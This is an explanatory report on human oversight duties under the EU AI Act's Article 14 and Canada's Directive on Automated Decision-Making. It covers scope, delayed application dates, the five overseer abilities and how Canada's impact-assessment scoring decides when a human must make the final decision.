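# Human Oversight Duties in the EU AI Act and Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making

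## What are the two instruments, and whom do they bind?

Human oversight duties require a person to watch over an automated system, judge its output and step in when it goes wrong. The EU's AI Act and Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making both contain such duties. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, covers companies and public bodies that build or use certain risky AI systems. The Canadian directive covers federal departments that use software to make or help make decisions about people.

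In a typical case, a benefits officer opens an application and sees that the department's software recommends denying it. The officer can approve or reject that recommendation. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* gives almost exactly this arrangement as an example of a use that the directive covers.

The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, gives one reason to require an officer even when software has already worked out an answer. It is often impossible to find out why an AI system reached a decision, so it can be hard to tell whether a job applicant or benefit claimant was treated unfairly. A person who reads the file may catch a mistake before it costs someone money, for instance because the file holds a fact that the system never received. The Canadian reason has more to do with administrative law. Statutes give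 an authorised official the power to decide, and that official owes the applicant a fair procedure. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* accordingly lists procedural fairness and due process among its expected results, alongside a general aim of more efficient, accurate and consistent decisions. Both reasons depend on the officer actually checking, and most criticism of these rules starts with that point.

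### Basic terms

*Human oversight* means that people monitor an automated system, judge its outputs and can intervene. It takes two forms. With a "human in the loop", a person decides every case. For example, a benefits officer sees each file, and nothing happens to the applicant until she acts. With a "human on the loop", the system acts by itself while a person supervises it. For example, a bank employee may watch software block thousands of suspicious card payments a day. The employee does not decide each block, but can correct one or switch the software off.

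At its higher impact levels, Canada's directive requires a human to make the final decision. Article 14 of the EU AI Act mainly requires that high-risk systems be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Depending on the system, oversight may meet that requirement with or without a human making the final decision.

An *override* is a human decision to disregard, change or reverse a system's output. If the officer grants the benefit despite the recommendation to deny it, she has overridden the system. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely, or rely too much, on an automated system's output. An officer with this bias might skim the evidence because the screen already shows an answer, or doubt her own correct reading of the evidence.

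*Token review* is human review that is recorded but has no real influence on the outcome. Suppose the officer has a minute for each file and approves whatever the software recommends. The record will still show her name and approval. She would not meet the standard in the Dutch data protection authority's guidance, described in Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, that human assessors should consider all relevant factors, including those beyond the algorithm's inputs. Counting overrides does not settle whether a review is token, because an officer who never overrides the system may have stopped thinking, or the system may be right nearly every time.

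### The AI Act: a statute for providers and deployers

The AI Act is legislation. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted it together, and as an EU "regulation" it applies directly in every member state. (The EU also passes laws called "directives", which each country must turn into national law. Canada's directive shares only the name.)

Most of the act's duties fall on providers and deployers. A *provider* develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A *deployer* uses a system under its own authority. If a city buys software to screen housing applications, the vendor is the provider and the city is the deployer. A city that builds its own software is both. The act generally applies to both private firms and public bodies, and a provider based outside the EU must comply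 if it sells into the EU market. The act does not cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

The oversight duties do not attach to AI in general. The European Commission describes four levels of risk, from banned practices down to minimal risk, and human oversight under Article 14 belongs to the *high-risk* level. A system can reach that level by two routes:

- **Its use appears in Annex III.** This list covers sensitive uses, such as sorting CVs for recruitment, scoring exams, credit scoring and deciding on access to public benefits.
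- **It is part of a regulated product.** Annex I lists EU product-safety laws, and AI that serves as a safety component under one of them can count as high-risk. The Commission's example is AI in robot-assisted surgery.

Under Article 6(3), a system listed in Annex III can be exempt from the high-risk classification if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. This exception does not cover systems that profile people. The act also applies only to AI systems, which it defines by their ability to infer from inputs how to generate outputs. A program that only applies rules written entirely by humans will usually fall outside this definition, even if its results can seriously harm someone.

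### Canada's directive: an internal policy for departments

Canada's directive is an instruction to the federal government's own departments, issued by the Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers that oversees how the government manages its money, staff and technology. It is not a statute, and Parliament did not vote on it. The Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which announced the 2023 changes, is a message from the government's Chief Information Officer to "Colleagues", meaning the heads of departments and their own information officers. The consequences of breaching the directive are also internal, whereas the AI Act provides for fines.

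The directive applies to about 97 federal institutions, according to the Government of Canada's scope guide, so it does not bind a bank, a private employer or a province. The Canada Revenue Agency is outside the directive because of its founding statute. The Canadian Armed Forces are outside it because they are not a "department" in the relevant law, although the Department of National Defence is inside. The privacy commissioner, the auditor general and other officers who report to Parliament are exempt. National security systems are also excluded, though the guide encourages departments to follow as many of the requirements as security permits.

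Within those departments the directive reaches further than the AI Act. An *automated decision system* is any technology that assists or replaces the judgment of a human decision-maker, and the technology need not be AI. The guide sets five conditions:

1. A covered department uses the system.
2. The department developed or procured it after 1 April 2020, or has significantly modified an older one since.
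3. The system plays a part in an *administrative decision*, meaning one that affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests.
4. It replaces or assists human judgment.
5. It is in production, so that its results touch real clients. A pilot counts if its outputs feed into real decisions.

The third condition includes systems that don't produce the final answer, so the directive applies even to one that only summarises a client's file for the officer or gives the client a score that the officer sees before deciding. Most borderline cases depend on the fourth condition. Software that rejects applicants under 18 because a regulation sets that age is out of scope, since no judgment is involved, but the directive does cover software that sorts applications by "complexity" using criteria the machine worked out for itself.

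"Client" has a wide meaning too. Before 2023 the directive dealt with services to people outside government, and the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* gives employment insurance and passports as examples. The current guide also covers decisions about federal employees and job candidates, so a department that uses an AI tool to filter résumés has to comply.

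The department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment for each system in scope. This scored questionnaire sets the system's impact level, which determines how much human involvement is required. A department that cannot meet a requirement can apply to a central review board for an exception.

### When the directive took effect, and who runs it now

The directive took effect on 1 April 2019, after an official launch on 4 March. Departments had a year to prepare. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* says all new systems had to comply from 1 April 2020, and dates the amendments to 1 April 2021, 25 April 2023 and 24 June 2025. The 2023 amendments widened the scope and added measures on explanation, bias testing and peer review. The 2025 amendments aimed to increase transparency, strengthen accountability for senior officials, and improve testing and monitoring.

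The Treasury Board issued the directive, and its administrative arm, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, ran it before Ottawa reorganised its digital bureaucracy in September 2026. The 2023 text makes the Chief Information Officer of Canada, who works within the Secretariat, responsible for government-wide guidance and for maintaining the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The reorganisation may have changed who looks after the directive.

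The new body, Digital Transformation Canada, takes over "selected functions" from the Secretariat, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Prime Minister Carney launches Digital Transformation Canada* (2026). The announcement does not specify those functions or mention the directive. The Logic, a Canadian business publication, described the incoming parts as the federal IT department, a software development shop and teams that ran applications. Their work is operational and very different from writing rules about automated decisions. A commentator at Governance Matters (2026), in *Implementing AI in Government*, read the change more broadly, as an effort to put digital policy and money in one place. If so, responsibility for the directive could eventually move.

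Without an announced transfer, it is sensible to assume that the Secretariat still administers the directive. The bill to create the new office had passed only its first reading when Morrison (2026) reported on it on 30 November in *'Digital transformation' office to make federal sites more user-friendly*. Even if the day-to-day work moved to that office, the departments' duties would stay the same until someone amended the directive.

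### Article 14 is not yet binding

The AI Act is taking effect more slowly. It is dated 13 June 2024 and entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its provisions start to apply in stages. The duties for high-risk systems, including human oversight, were generally due to apply from 2 August 2026 but did not start then.

The European Commission proposed a delay on 19 November 2025 as part of a larger package of changes to digital law. Lawmakers then split off the AI part and hurried it through so that the new dates would take effect before the old deadline, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. The resulting law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), is known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline.

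| High-risk systems | Original date | Date now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products regulated under Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | 2 August 2030 |

As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet bind anyone. Neither do the related duties of deployers, such as assigning competent people to the oversight role. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, names human oversight among the postponed obligations. Canada's directive, by contrast, has applied to new systems for more than six years.

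The EU's stated reason for the delay is that technical standards, which give companies a concrete way to comply, were late, as were the national authorities meant to supervise those companies. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus postponed this problem without fixing it. She has a point about the oversight duty, at least in the narrow sense that the main change for most systems is the date it takes effect.

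The Omnibus removes machinery from the direct scope of the high-risk requirements. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the EU's separate machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

The act also exempts any high-risk system that is on the market or in service before the start date for its obligations, until the system's design changes significantly. The exemption covers a type and model rather than individual copies, so a vendor that lawfully sells the first copy of a credit-scoring product in November 2027 can go on selling identical copies for years without meeting Article 14. The exemption has no end date for private users.

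Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must take the necessary steps to comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design has changed. An EU benefits office that starts using a recommendation tool in 2027 could therefore use it for about three years before Article 14 applies. The Omnibus delayed the start date but kept this deadline, so more systems now qualify as "older", but public bodies have less time between the two dates.

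In the meantime, that office is still subject to Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. The Dutch guidance on human intervention concerns that article. Article 4 of the AI Act, on staff training, has also applied since February 2025. It originally required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy", but the Omnibus weakened this to a duty to take measures to support its development.

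## What must Article 14 of the AI Act make possible for human overseers?

Article 14 governs what a high-risk system must let its overseers do, but not how they decide particular cases. If a benefits office buys a fully compliant tool and an officer then approves every recommendation without opening the files, her conduct does not put the vendor in breach of Article 14. The office's own oversight duties come mainly from Article 26, which is much less detailed.

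Article 14 has five paragraphs. The Digital Omnibus delayed their application without changing their wording. The European Commission's *Article 14* page reproduces the text as it stood on 27 July 2026.

### Oversight as a design requirement

Paragraph 1 requires providers to design and develop high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. The design must include "appropriate human-machine interface tools". In the benefits office, these would be the screen that shows the officer a recommendation, the alerts that interrupt her and the controls that let her change the result. The duty depends heavily on the word "effectively", which the act does not define.

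Under paragraph 2, human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The provider has to consider both the intended use and any misuse it could reasonably foresee. For example, if a vendor sells a tool that sorts benefit files by urgency, and officers will predictably come to treat "low urgency" as a sign of a weak claim, the vendor has to plan for that too. The paragraph emphasises risks that persist after the provider has met the act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy. The overseer is therefore there partly to catch errors the provider missed, which are unlikely to be easy to spot.

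Human autonomy does not appear among these purposes, as Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, point out. Earlier EU ethics guidelines had linked oversight to autonomy, whereas Article 14 mentions only risk. This matters in practice, because a provider can argue that its system needs only as much oversight as the risks justify. An applicant, for her part, cannot use Article 14 to insist that a human decide her claim. (Article 22 of the GDPR may give her a better argument.)

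Under paragraph 3, oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". Software that stops payments automatically would normally need stronger measures than software that drafts a suggestion for an officer. The provider can build measures into the system where technically feasible, such as blocking a denial until the officer has opened the evidence. It can also specify measures for the deployer to carry out, such as having a second officer read every refusal of disability benefit. The paragraph allows either type of measure or both.

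In both cases, paragraph 3 has the provider work out the measures before it sells the system, when it may know little about the office's staffing or caseload. Corrêa and colleagues list this division of duties among the reasons why the act only partly supports fair decisions. Their criticism seems right, because the provider knows the model but has to specify oversight that also depends on work the office knows better.

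### The five abilities

Paragraph 4 is the most concrete part of the article. The provider must supply the system in such a way that the people assigned to oversee it "are enabled, as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

1. understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions;
2. remain aware of automation bias;
3. interpret its output correctly;
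4. decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
5. intervene in its operation, or stop it so that it comes to a halt in a safe state.

"Enabled" means that the provider supplies the means, whether or not anyone uses them. "As appropriate and proportionate" lets the requirement vary, so a CV-sorting program does not need the same emergency stop as a surgical robot. It also lets a provider argue that a weak version of some ability is good enough for its product.

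A guide from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), turns this list into measures a company can implement. It came out of a Spanish pilot in which companies, experts and likely regulators worked through the act's requirements. The guide is not binding, and its revision of 10 December 2025 predates the Omnibus. Its two invented examples are a system that proposes how much social aid a family should receive and a "smart" insulin pump that proposes doses for a patient.

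*Understanding and monitoring.* For the aid system, AESIA wants the officials in charge to get plain-language information on whether the system follows the aid policy, how often its predictions of social exclusion come true, and whether it treats similar families alike. Technicians should get the same information in technical form. For the pump, AESIA imagines a physical fault that corrupts the blood readings. The system then proposes a wrong dose, and no doctor checks it. A doctor who saw only the proposed dose would be unlikely to notice the fault. She would also need the readings, and preferably an alert that the sensor had failed.

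To keep overseers aware of automation bias, AESIA proposes a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs. The aid system might propose an amount that makes no sense given the family's income and needs, and the official has to spot the mistake, mark it and enter the correct range. The provider builds this mode for test environments only, since planting errors in live cases could harm real families. The deployer runs it before launch and during training, and analyses how its staff respond. This is the most useful idea in the guide, because it produces evidence about whether a particular person catches errors. However, AESIA does not set a pass mark, so an office with poor results would have to work out for itself what to do about them.

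To help overseers interpret the output, AESIA recommends explanations that move from the general to the particular, language that suits the reader, and counterfactuals, which describe what would have changed the result. For example, an officer might read that a claim would have succeeded if the family's monthly income had been €200 lower. If she then sees from the file that the system counted a €200 payment twice, she has found the error, which a score of 0.41 alone would have done little to reveal.

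So that people can override the system, AESIA wants it to record both what it proposed and what the responsible person finally did. AESIA also asks the deployer to choose how much autonomy the system gets, and the provider to build the mechanisms for that choice. For high-risk uses, it usually recommends a human in the loop. It is wary of a human on the loop because some harm to people's rights is hard to reverse. In the aid example, a public official reviews each family's request and sets the final amount.

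This recommendation is stricter than Article 14, which expresses no general preference between the two arrangements. AESIA accepts in its guide that a person often cannot check every action when there are very many, yet it recommends checking every action in high-risk cases even at high volume. The guide gives no figure for how many cases one person can handle.

AESIA wants systems at every level of autonomy to have a mechanism for immediate deactivation and a continuity plan for resuming the underlying work. An aid office that stops its system could return applications to a manual queue. Stopping a medical device needs more thought, since a patient may still need insulin after someone has switched off the software. The act allows for this by requiring a halt "in a safe state", which may not mean turning everything off.

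On understanding and interpretation, the guide mostly refers readers to a companion guide on transparency, but its advice on forced errors, logging and deactivation is specific enough for an engineer to use.

### Two people for remote biometric identification

Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification systems, which identify people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing biometric data with a reference database. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the example of software that searches camera footage from transport hubs for a fugitive's way of walking. A border gate that only compares a traveller's face with her passport photo does not count, because it verifies that she is who she claims to be, but it would count if it also checked her face against a criminal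 database.

With these systems, the deployer may not act or decide on the basis of an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. "Separately" presumably means that one person cannot simply countersign the other's conclusion. This is the only place where Article 14 requires human confirmation before a particular decision can be made. Even here, the text works through design, since the provider's oversight measures must ensure that the deployer follows the rule.

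A wide exception to the two-person requirement covers systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, but only where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate. In these areas, a mistaken match can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry. The exception removes only the second check, so the rest of Article 14 still applies. Article 26(10) separately bars police from taking a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on a match from a system that searches footage after the event.

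### What the deployer has to do

The provider passes the oversight duty on to the deployer through the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the provider must describe the system's accuracy, its limitations and the foreseeable circumstances in which it could create risks. It must also set out the Article 14 oversight measures, including any technical aids for interpreting outputs. If the vendor of a benefits tool knows that it performs badly for self-employed applicants, the officer using it should be able to learn this from the instructions and check those applications more carefully.

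Article 26 then applies to the office. The German engineering association VDE lists the deployer's main oversight tasks as following the instructions, implementing the oversight measures, making sure the input data suit the system's purpose, and suspending use if risks or malfunctions arise. The input data duty covers only data the deployer controls.

The central duty, in Article 26(2), is that the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. In the benefits office, competence would include knowing benefits law well enough to recognise a wrong recommendation. Training would cover this system's particular weaknesses. Authority would mean that the officer can reject a recommendation without first persuading her manager. "Support" is the vaguest of the four terms. It could reasonably include enough time to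 read the file, but the act does not specify how much.

Article 26(3) preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources and activities when it implements the provider's measures. This makes sense for a law that covers hospitals, banks and border agencies. It also means the act has few provisions on staffing, workload or supervision, and Corrêa and colleagues count this lack of organisational provisions as another gap.

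Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, makes a similar argument about the overseers. The act requires them to have certain qualifications but, in her view, does too little to ensure the quality of their work. She wants organisations to set performance standards for human reviewers and to evaluate those reviewers in their impact assessments. She warns that without continuous checks, oversight could make things worse for the people affected. Most of this seems practical, since an office that already measures its software's error rate could measure its reviewers' too. Her suggestion that organisations also set criteria for reviewers' "moral character" would be much harder to apply fairly.

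Article 27 requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental-rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. This duty covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A public benefits office would have to do an assessment, but an ordinary private employer with a CV-sorting tool generally would not. In the assessment, the deployer must identify who could be harmed and how, describe how it will implement human oversight, and set out what it will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. It must then report the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the act.

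Article 27 requires an office to write down who will oversee the system before anyone relies on it. An office that planned to give one officer 400 files a day would at least have to describe an arrangement that looks inadequate. But an office can write this description without testing whether its officers catch mistakes.

### Systems that escape the duty

All of this depends on the system counting as high-risk. Under Article 6(3), a provider can exempt a system that appears in Annex III if the system meets at least one of four conditions. The European Commission's draft guidelines illustrate each of them:

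| The system only... | Example that could qualify | Example that would not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| performs a narrow procedural task | sorting school applications by the grade applied for | labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" |
| improves the result of a completed human activity | flagging contradictions in finished work | proposing a substantially different solution |
| detects patterns in past decisions, or deviations from them | analysing completed eligibility checks for quality control | proposing outcomes on live cases |
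| prepares for an assessment | showing an officer the relevant legal provisions | recommending a result in the case |

The benefits tool that recommends denial fails this test. The Commission considers that a specific recommendation or evaluation of a case plays a decisive role, even when a human makes the final decision. Under the draft, a provider cannot obtain the exemption simply by adding a requirement for human involvement or by splitting one tool into several harmless-looking modules. If the modules' joint output materially influences an individual decision, the Commission assesses them as a single system.

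Profiling always rules out the exemption. It means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone's personal characteristics, such as their economic situation, health or reliability. Many tools for benefits, hiring and lending do this. The rule can also apply when a system profiles the people who operate it. The Commission describes a tool that looks for inconsistencies in a company's recruitment decisions and loses the exemption because it evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

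A provider that qualifies is exempt from all the high-risk duties, and its customers are exempt from theirs, including Article 26. The provider itself assesses whether it qualifies. According to the draft, it must document its reasoning before it sells the system and register the system in an EU database. Market surveillance authorities can re-examine the classification and penalize a provider that misclassified its system to get around the rules. Until someone checks, a mistaken assessment leaves officers and applicants without the protection of Article 14.

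The draft also covers systems that detect deviations from past decisions. Such a system may lead to a change in an earlier human assessment only after "proper human review". The Commission says this review should be meaningful and comprehensive, and should weigh the system's result together with the material behind the original assessment. This guidance describes good review more fully than Article 14 does, although Article 14 does not apply to these systems.

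### Standards and guidelines in late 2026

Providers were supposed to get more precise instructions from a *harmonised standard*, a voluntary technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal has cited such a standard, authorities presume that a provider who follows it meets the legal requirements it covers. The oversight standard was still a draft in late 2026.

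Germany's standards body, DIN, published the draft, prEN 18229-3, on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October (catalogue entry for *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). The Spanish guide still refers to an earlier plan to cover oversight, logging and transparency in one document. By May 2026, Part 1 of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) covered only logging, and oversight now has its own part.

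DIN's table of contents suggests what the drafters think is missing from the law. It has headings for how quickly a person must react, for "overload and conflict", for "testing for automation bias", and for cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. It separates continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert, and retrospective review. Disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, which Article 14 puts into a single clause, each have their own entry. For remote biometric identification, the headings include technical prevention of unreviewed outputs and mechanisms to keep reviewers independent.

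The standard may not help an office manager much. According to the scope statement in *AI trustworthiness framework*, published by the British standards body BSI, it is primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, and it is not specific to any sector. A general standard could, for example, require a provider to consider overload without specifying how many asylum files a caseworker can read in a day.

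CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional procedure to speed up AI standards. If the public enquiry goes well, the bodies skip the formal vote and leave the comments for the next version. If the oversight draft takes this route, its first edition could appear sooner but with known problems still in it. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced a request to the Commission to make the drafting process more open.

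At least one related standard, EN 18286:2026 on quality management, is further along. According to Digital Policy Alert, it became applicable on 14 October 2026 after its citation in the Official Journal. It covers how a provider runs its compliance processes, so it does not fill the gap on oversight.

The Commission's guidelines are also incomplete. It published the draft on high-risk classification on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 July. The compliance company Secure Privacy reports that the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year, but the Commission still described the guidelines as a draft on its help site in late October. Even the final version would not settle the main questions about oversight, because the guidelines cover only whether a system is high-risk. The Commission has left the requirements for such systems to later guidelines.

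Those later guidelines matter more here. A Commission plan, reprinted as *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, scheduled several of them for 2026, including guidance on applying the high-risk requirements, guidance on the duties of providers and deployers, and a template for the fundamental-rights impact assessment. None of this guidance will bind the courts, and the Court of Justice of the European Union has final authority to interpret the act.

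### What the text leaves open

The biggest uncertainty is how well oversight must work to count as effective. If a benefits tool makes 50 wrong recommendations in every 1,000 and officers catch 10, their oversight could be called effective because ten people got correct decisions that the software alone would have denied them, or a failure because 40 errors got past a check meant to stop them. Article 14 sets no minimum rate for catching errors, and it does not settle what the officers' results should be compared with. Officers using the software might do better than the software alone but worse than they would have done without it.

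The act also sets no limit on how many cases one person may oversee. In an eight-hour day, an officer could give 24 files 20 minutes each, or 480 files one minute each. A regulator would have a good case that the second workload violates the requirements of effective oversight and necessary support, but the office could reply that the act contains no number and leaves it free to organise its own work. Corrêa and colleagues mention lack of time as a standard objection to human oversight, and criticise the act for not addressing how long oversight should last.

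Under Article 43, providers of most Annex III systems assess their own compliance, including with the human oversight requirements. Biometric systems may need an independent assessment, particularly if the provider has not fully applied harmonised standards. Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and thresholds that they define beforehand. These could include the share of errors that overseers catch, but Article 14 does not require this.

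*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes tests ranging from checklists to experiments that measure whether oversight works in a specific setting. A checklist might include whether someone has told the overseer about the tendency to trust AI outputs too much. Checklists are cheap and easy to audit, but an officer could pass every item and still miss most errors. Experiments come much closer to testing what "effectively" seems to mean in Article 14, but they are expensive, and their results may not carry over from one office to another.

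The division between provider and deployer makes this harder. The vendor can test its interface on volunteers, but it cannot reproduce every customer's backlog, staff and management pressure. The benefits office works under those conditions, but Article 26 does not explicitly require it to measure how often its officers catch mistakes. AESIA's forced-error mode would be one way to test this, with the vendor supplying planted errors for the office's own staff to catch. For now, this is only a suggestion in a non-binding guide.

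## When does Canada's directive require a human to make the decision?

Canada's directive requires a human to make the final decision when a system is rated at impact Level III or IV. Each system's score on the Algorithmic Impact Assessment places it at one of four levels. A system at Level I or II may decide by itself, so a department can refuse someone's benefit claim without any official looking at it. Article 14 of the AI Act, by contrast, mostly leaves open whether a person or a system decides a case.

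### From questionnaire to impact level

The department completes the assessment at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes live, then publishes the final results. Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes the current version, which has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. The risk points add up to the *raw impact score*:

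| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points | What the questions cover |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Project | 10 | 22 | why the department wants to automate, and whom the program serves |
| System | 9 | 17 | what the system can do and who built it |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | whether it can explain its outputs and whether it keeps learning |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | the kind of decision the system makes or supports |
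| Impact | 20 | 52 | effects on rights, health and income, and how easily they can be reversed |
| Data | 16 | 55 | personal information, security classification, bias and accuracy |

If the department earns no deduction for mitigation, it divides the raw score by 169 to get a percentage. Level I runs from 0 to 25 per cent, Level II from 26 to 50, Level III from 51 to 75 and Level IV from 76 to 100. The lowest whole-number raw score that clearly reaches Level III is 87.

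Data carries slightly more points than impact, so the seriousness of a decision doesn't by itself guarantee a human decision-maker. Suppose a tool decides disability pensions, and the department gets the maximum score for both the decision and its impact. That makes 60 points, or 36 per cent, which is only Level II. The tool needs another 27 points from the other four areas before a human has to decide. A real pension tool would probably pick up many of those points, since it would use sensitive medical data.

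The 2023 text of the directive gives a different impression of how the levels are calculated, because it describes Level III simply as decisions with high impacts that can be difficult to reverse. A draft that officials circulated in November 2024, Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), came closer to the actual calculation by adding the technology, the data and the people affected to the description of each level.

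The rule for unknown answers is harder to defend. A department that doesn't know the answer to a question must select the option with the lowest score. This is sensible for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm, but for risk questions it makes a system look safer when the department knows less about it. If complete answers would give a tool 95 points, but the department is unsure about questions that would add 11 of them, it records 84. That score is just under 50 per cent, so the tool drops from Level III to Level II.

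The second assessment should correct some of this, because by then the department has a finished system to describe. It may not help if the department bought a model and the vendor does not disclose how it works. Giving a question the highest score until someone finds the answer would be more cautious, and would give departments a reason to ask.

### How mitigation can remove the human decision-maker

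The mitigation questions can also move a system across the line. Take a benefits department whose claims tool has a raw score of 95:

1. 95 divided by 169 is 56 per cent. The tool is at Level III, and an officer must make the final decision.
2. The department adds up its mitigation points. The threshold for a deduction is 80 per cent of 77, which is 61.6, so it needs 62 points.
3. With 61 points, nothing changes. With 62, it deducts 15 per cent from the raw score, and 95 becomes 80.75.
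4. 80.75 divided by 169 is 48 per cent. The tool is now at Level II, where it may decide claims without direct human involvement.

The deduction can move a system with a raw score from 87 to 99 from Level III to Level II. A few scores just outside that range fall between 50 and 51 per cent, where the published brackets leave a gap, so their level depends on rounding. The same deduction can move a system with a raw score between 129 and 149 from Level IV to Level III. A human still makes the decision at Level III, but under the 2023 text the system no longer needs the Treasury Board's approval.

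A department can earn up to 10 mitigation points for consultations and the other 67 for measures on data quality, procedural fairness and privacy, such as audit trails, a recourse process and a privacy impact assessment. It could therefore reach 62 points without consulting anyone. It also gets some points for measures the directive already requires, such as providing applicable recourse options at every level.

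Some of these measures make an automated decision less dangerous. If the claims tool misreads a woman's income, an audit trail and a quick appeal may eventually get her the money, though she still has to notice the mistake and wait for the correction. A privacy assessment will not help her get it. The deduction applies once the total reaches 62, regardless of which measures earned the points.

The department answers the mitigation questions before the project has an impact level, and those answers help to set it. The level then determines which further measures the directive requires, such as training and peer review. According to the Secretariat's page, implementing these required measures "does not alter the impact level assigned to a project". This is consistent with the role of the mitigation answers, because the required measures come after the level is set. If the claims tool comes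 out at Level III and the department trains its officers as required, the tool stays at Level III.

Only a new assessment with updated information can change the level. The department must complete a second assessment before launch and keep reviewing it afterwards, so safeguards added after the first assessment can still lower the level. For example, if the department had 55 mitigation points at the design stage, then built an audit trail and a better recourse process that raised its score to 62, the second assessment would apply the deduction.

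Departments do receive the deduction. In an assessment by Public Services and Procurement Canada, the federal government's purchasing department, the deduction lowered a Level II system's raw score of 54 by 15 per cent, to a current score of 46 after rounding. That assessment used an older version of the questionnaire, and its 37 mitigation points would fall far short of today's threshold. It also does not show that any system operates without a human decision-maker because of the deduction.

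### What comes with each level

The level also determines how much training staff receive, who reviews the system from outside and who approves its launch. These were the requirements in the 2023 text, which the Treasury Board has since amended:

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human involvement | system may decide alone | system may decide alone | specific intervention points; human makes the final decision | same as Level III |
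| Training | none | documentation on design and functions | documentation and completed courses | documentation, recurring courses and proof of completion |
| Peer review | none | at least one expert | at least one expert | at least two experts |
| Approval to operate | none | none | deputy head | Treasury Board |

Several protections begin together at Level III. If the mitigation deduction lowers the claims tool to Level II, the department no longer needs an officer to make the final decision, staff to complete a course, or the deputy head (its most senior official) to approve the launch. Only the peer-review requirement stays the same. The mitigation measures might justify relaxing one of these three protections, but it's less clear why they should relax all of them.

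The outside expert can come from another government institution, a university, a relevant non-governmental organisation or a contracted vendor. In 2023 the department could instead publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* requires reviewers to have, or be able to obtain, the right security clearance, and lets the department accept a combination of education and experience in place of relevant work experience. A Level I system needs no peer review, so nobody outside the department has to check whether it belongs at Level I.

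The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for one workload tool, which helps a program prioritize active claims, place it at the lowest level, with a score of 30 under an older version of the rules. The tool needed no peer review or notice to clients, and decisions could be made without direct human involvement.

The November 2024 draft would have tightened several of these requirements. It proposed role-based training at every level, with recurring training on the technology at Levels III and IV. An assistant deputy minister, the senior official in charge of the program, would have approved systems at Levels I and II. The draft also removed the journal alternative, and peer reviewers would have examined the impact assessment as well as the system. The last change matters for human involvement because an expert who reads only the technical documents may never see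 the answers that kept a system at Level II.

### The human-involvement rule and its versions

At Levels III and IV, the 2023 text requires the decision-making process to include "specific human intervention points" and requires a human to make the final decision. The directive does not define an intervention point. In a benefits office, it could mean the moment when an officer compares the claimant's bank statements with the income the system recorded. A department might also try to count a clerk's check that the form has a signature.

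The second condition is firmer because it requires a person to make the final decision, but it doesn't specify how. On a literal reading, an officer who approves a recommendation after ten seconds has made the final decision.

The November 2024 draft kept the requirement that a human make the final decision, but replaced the intervention points with "clearly defined human involvement". It added that humans review the system's decisions or recommendations "for accuracy and appropriateness" and can override them. A check for accuracy would catch a mistake such as counting the same wage payment twice. Appropriateness seems to go further, so an officer who checked only the arithmetic would not meet the standard. For example, the system may correctly calculate a penalty for a late form, but the penalty may be wrong for a claimant who was in hospital when the form was due.

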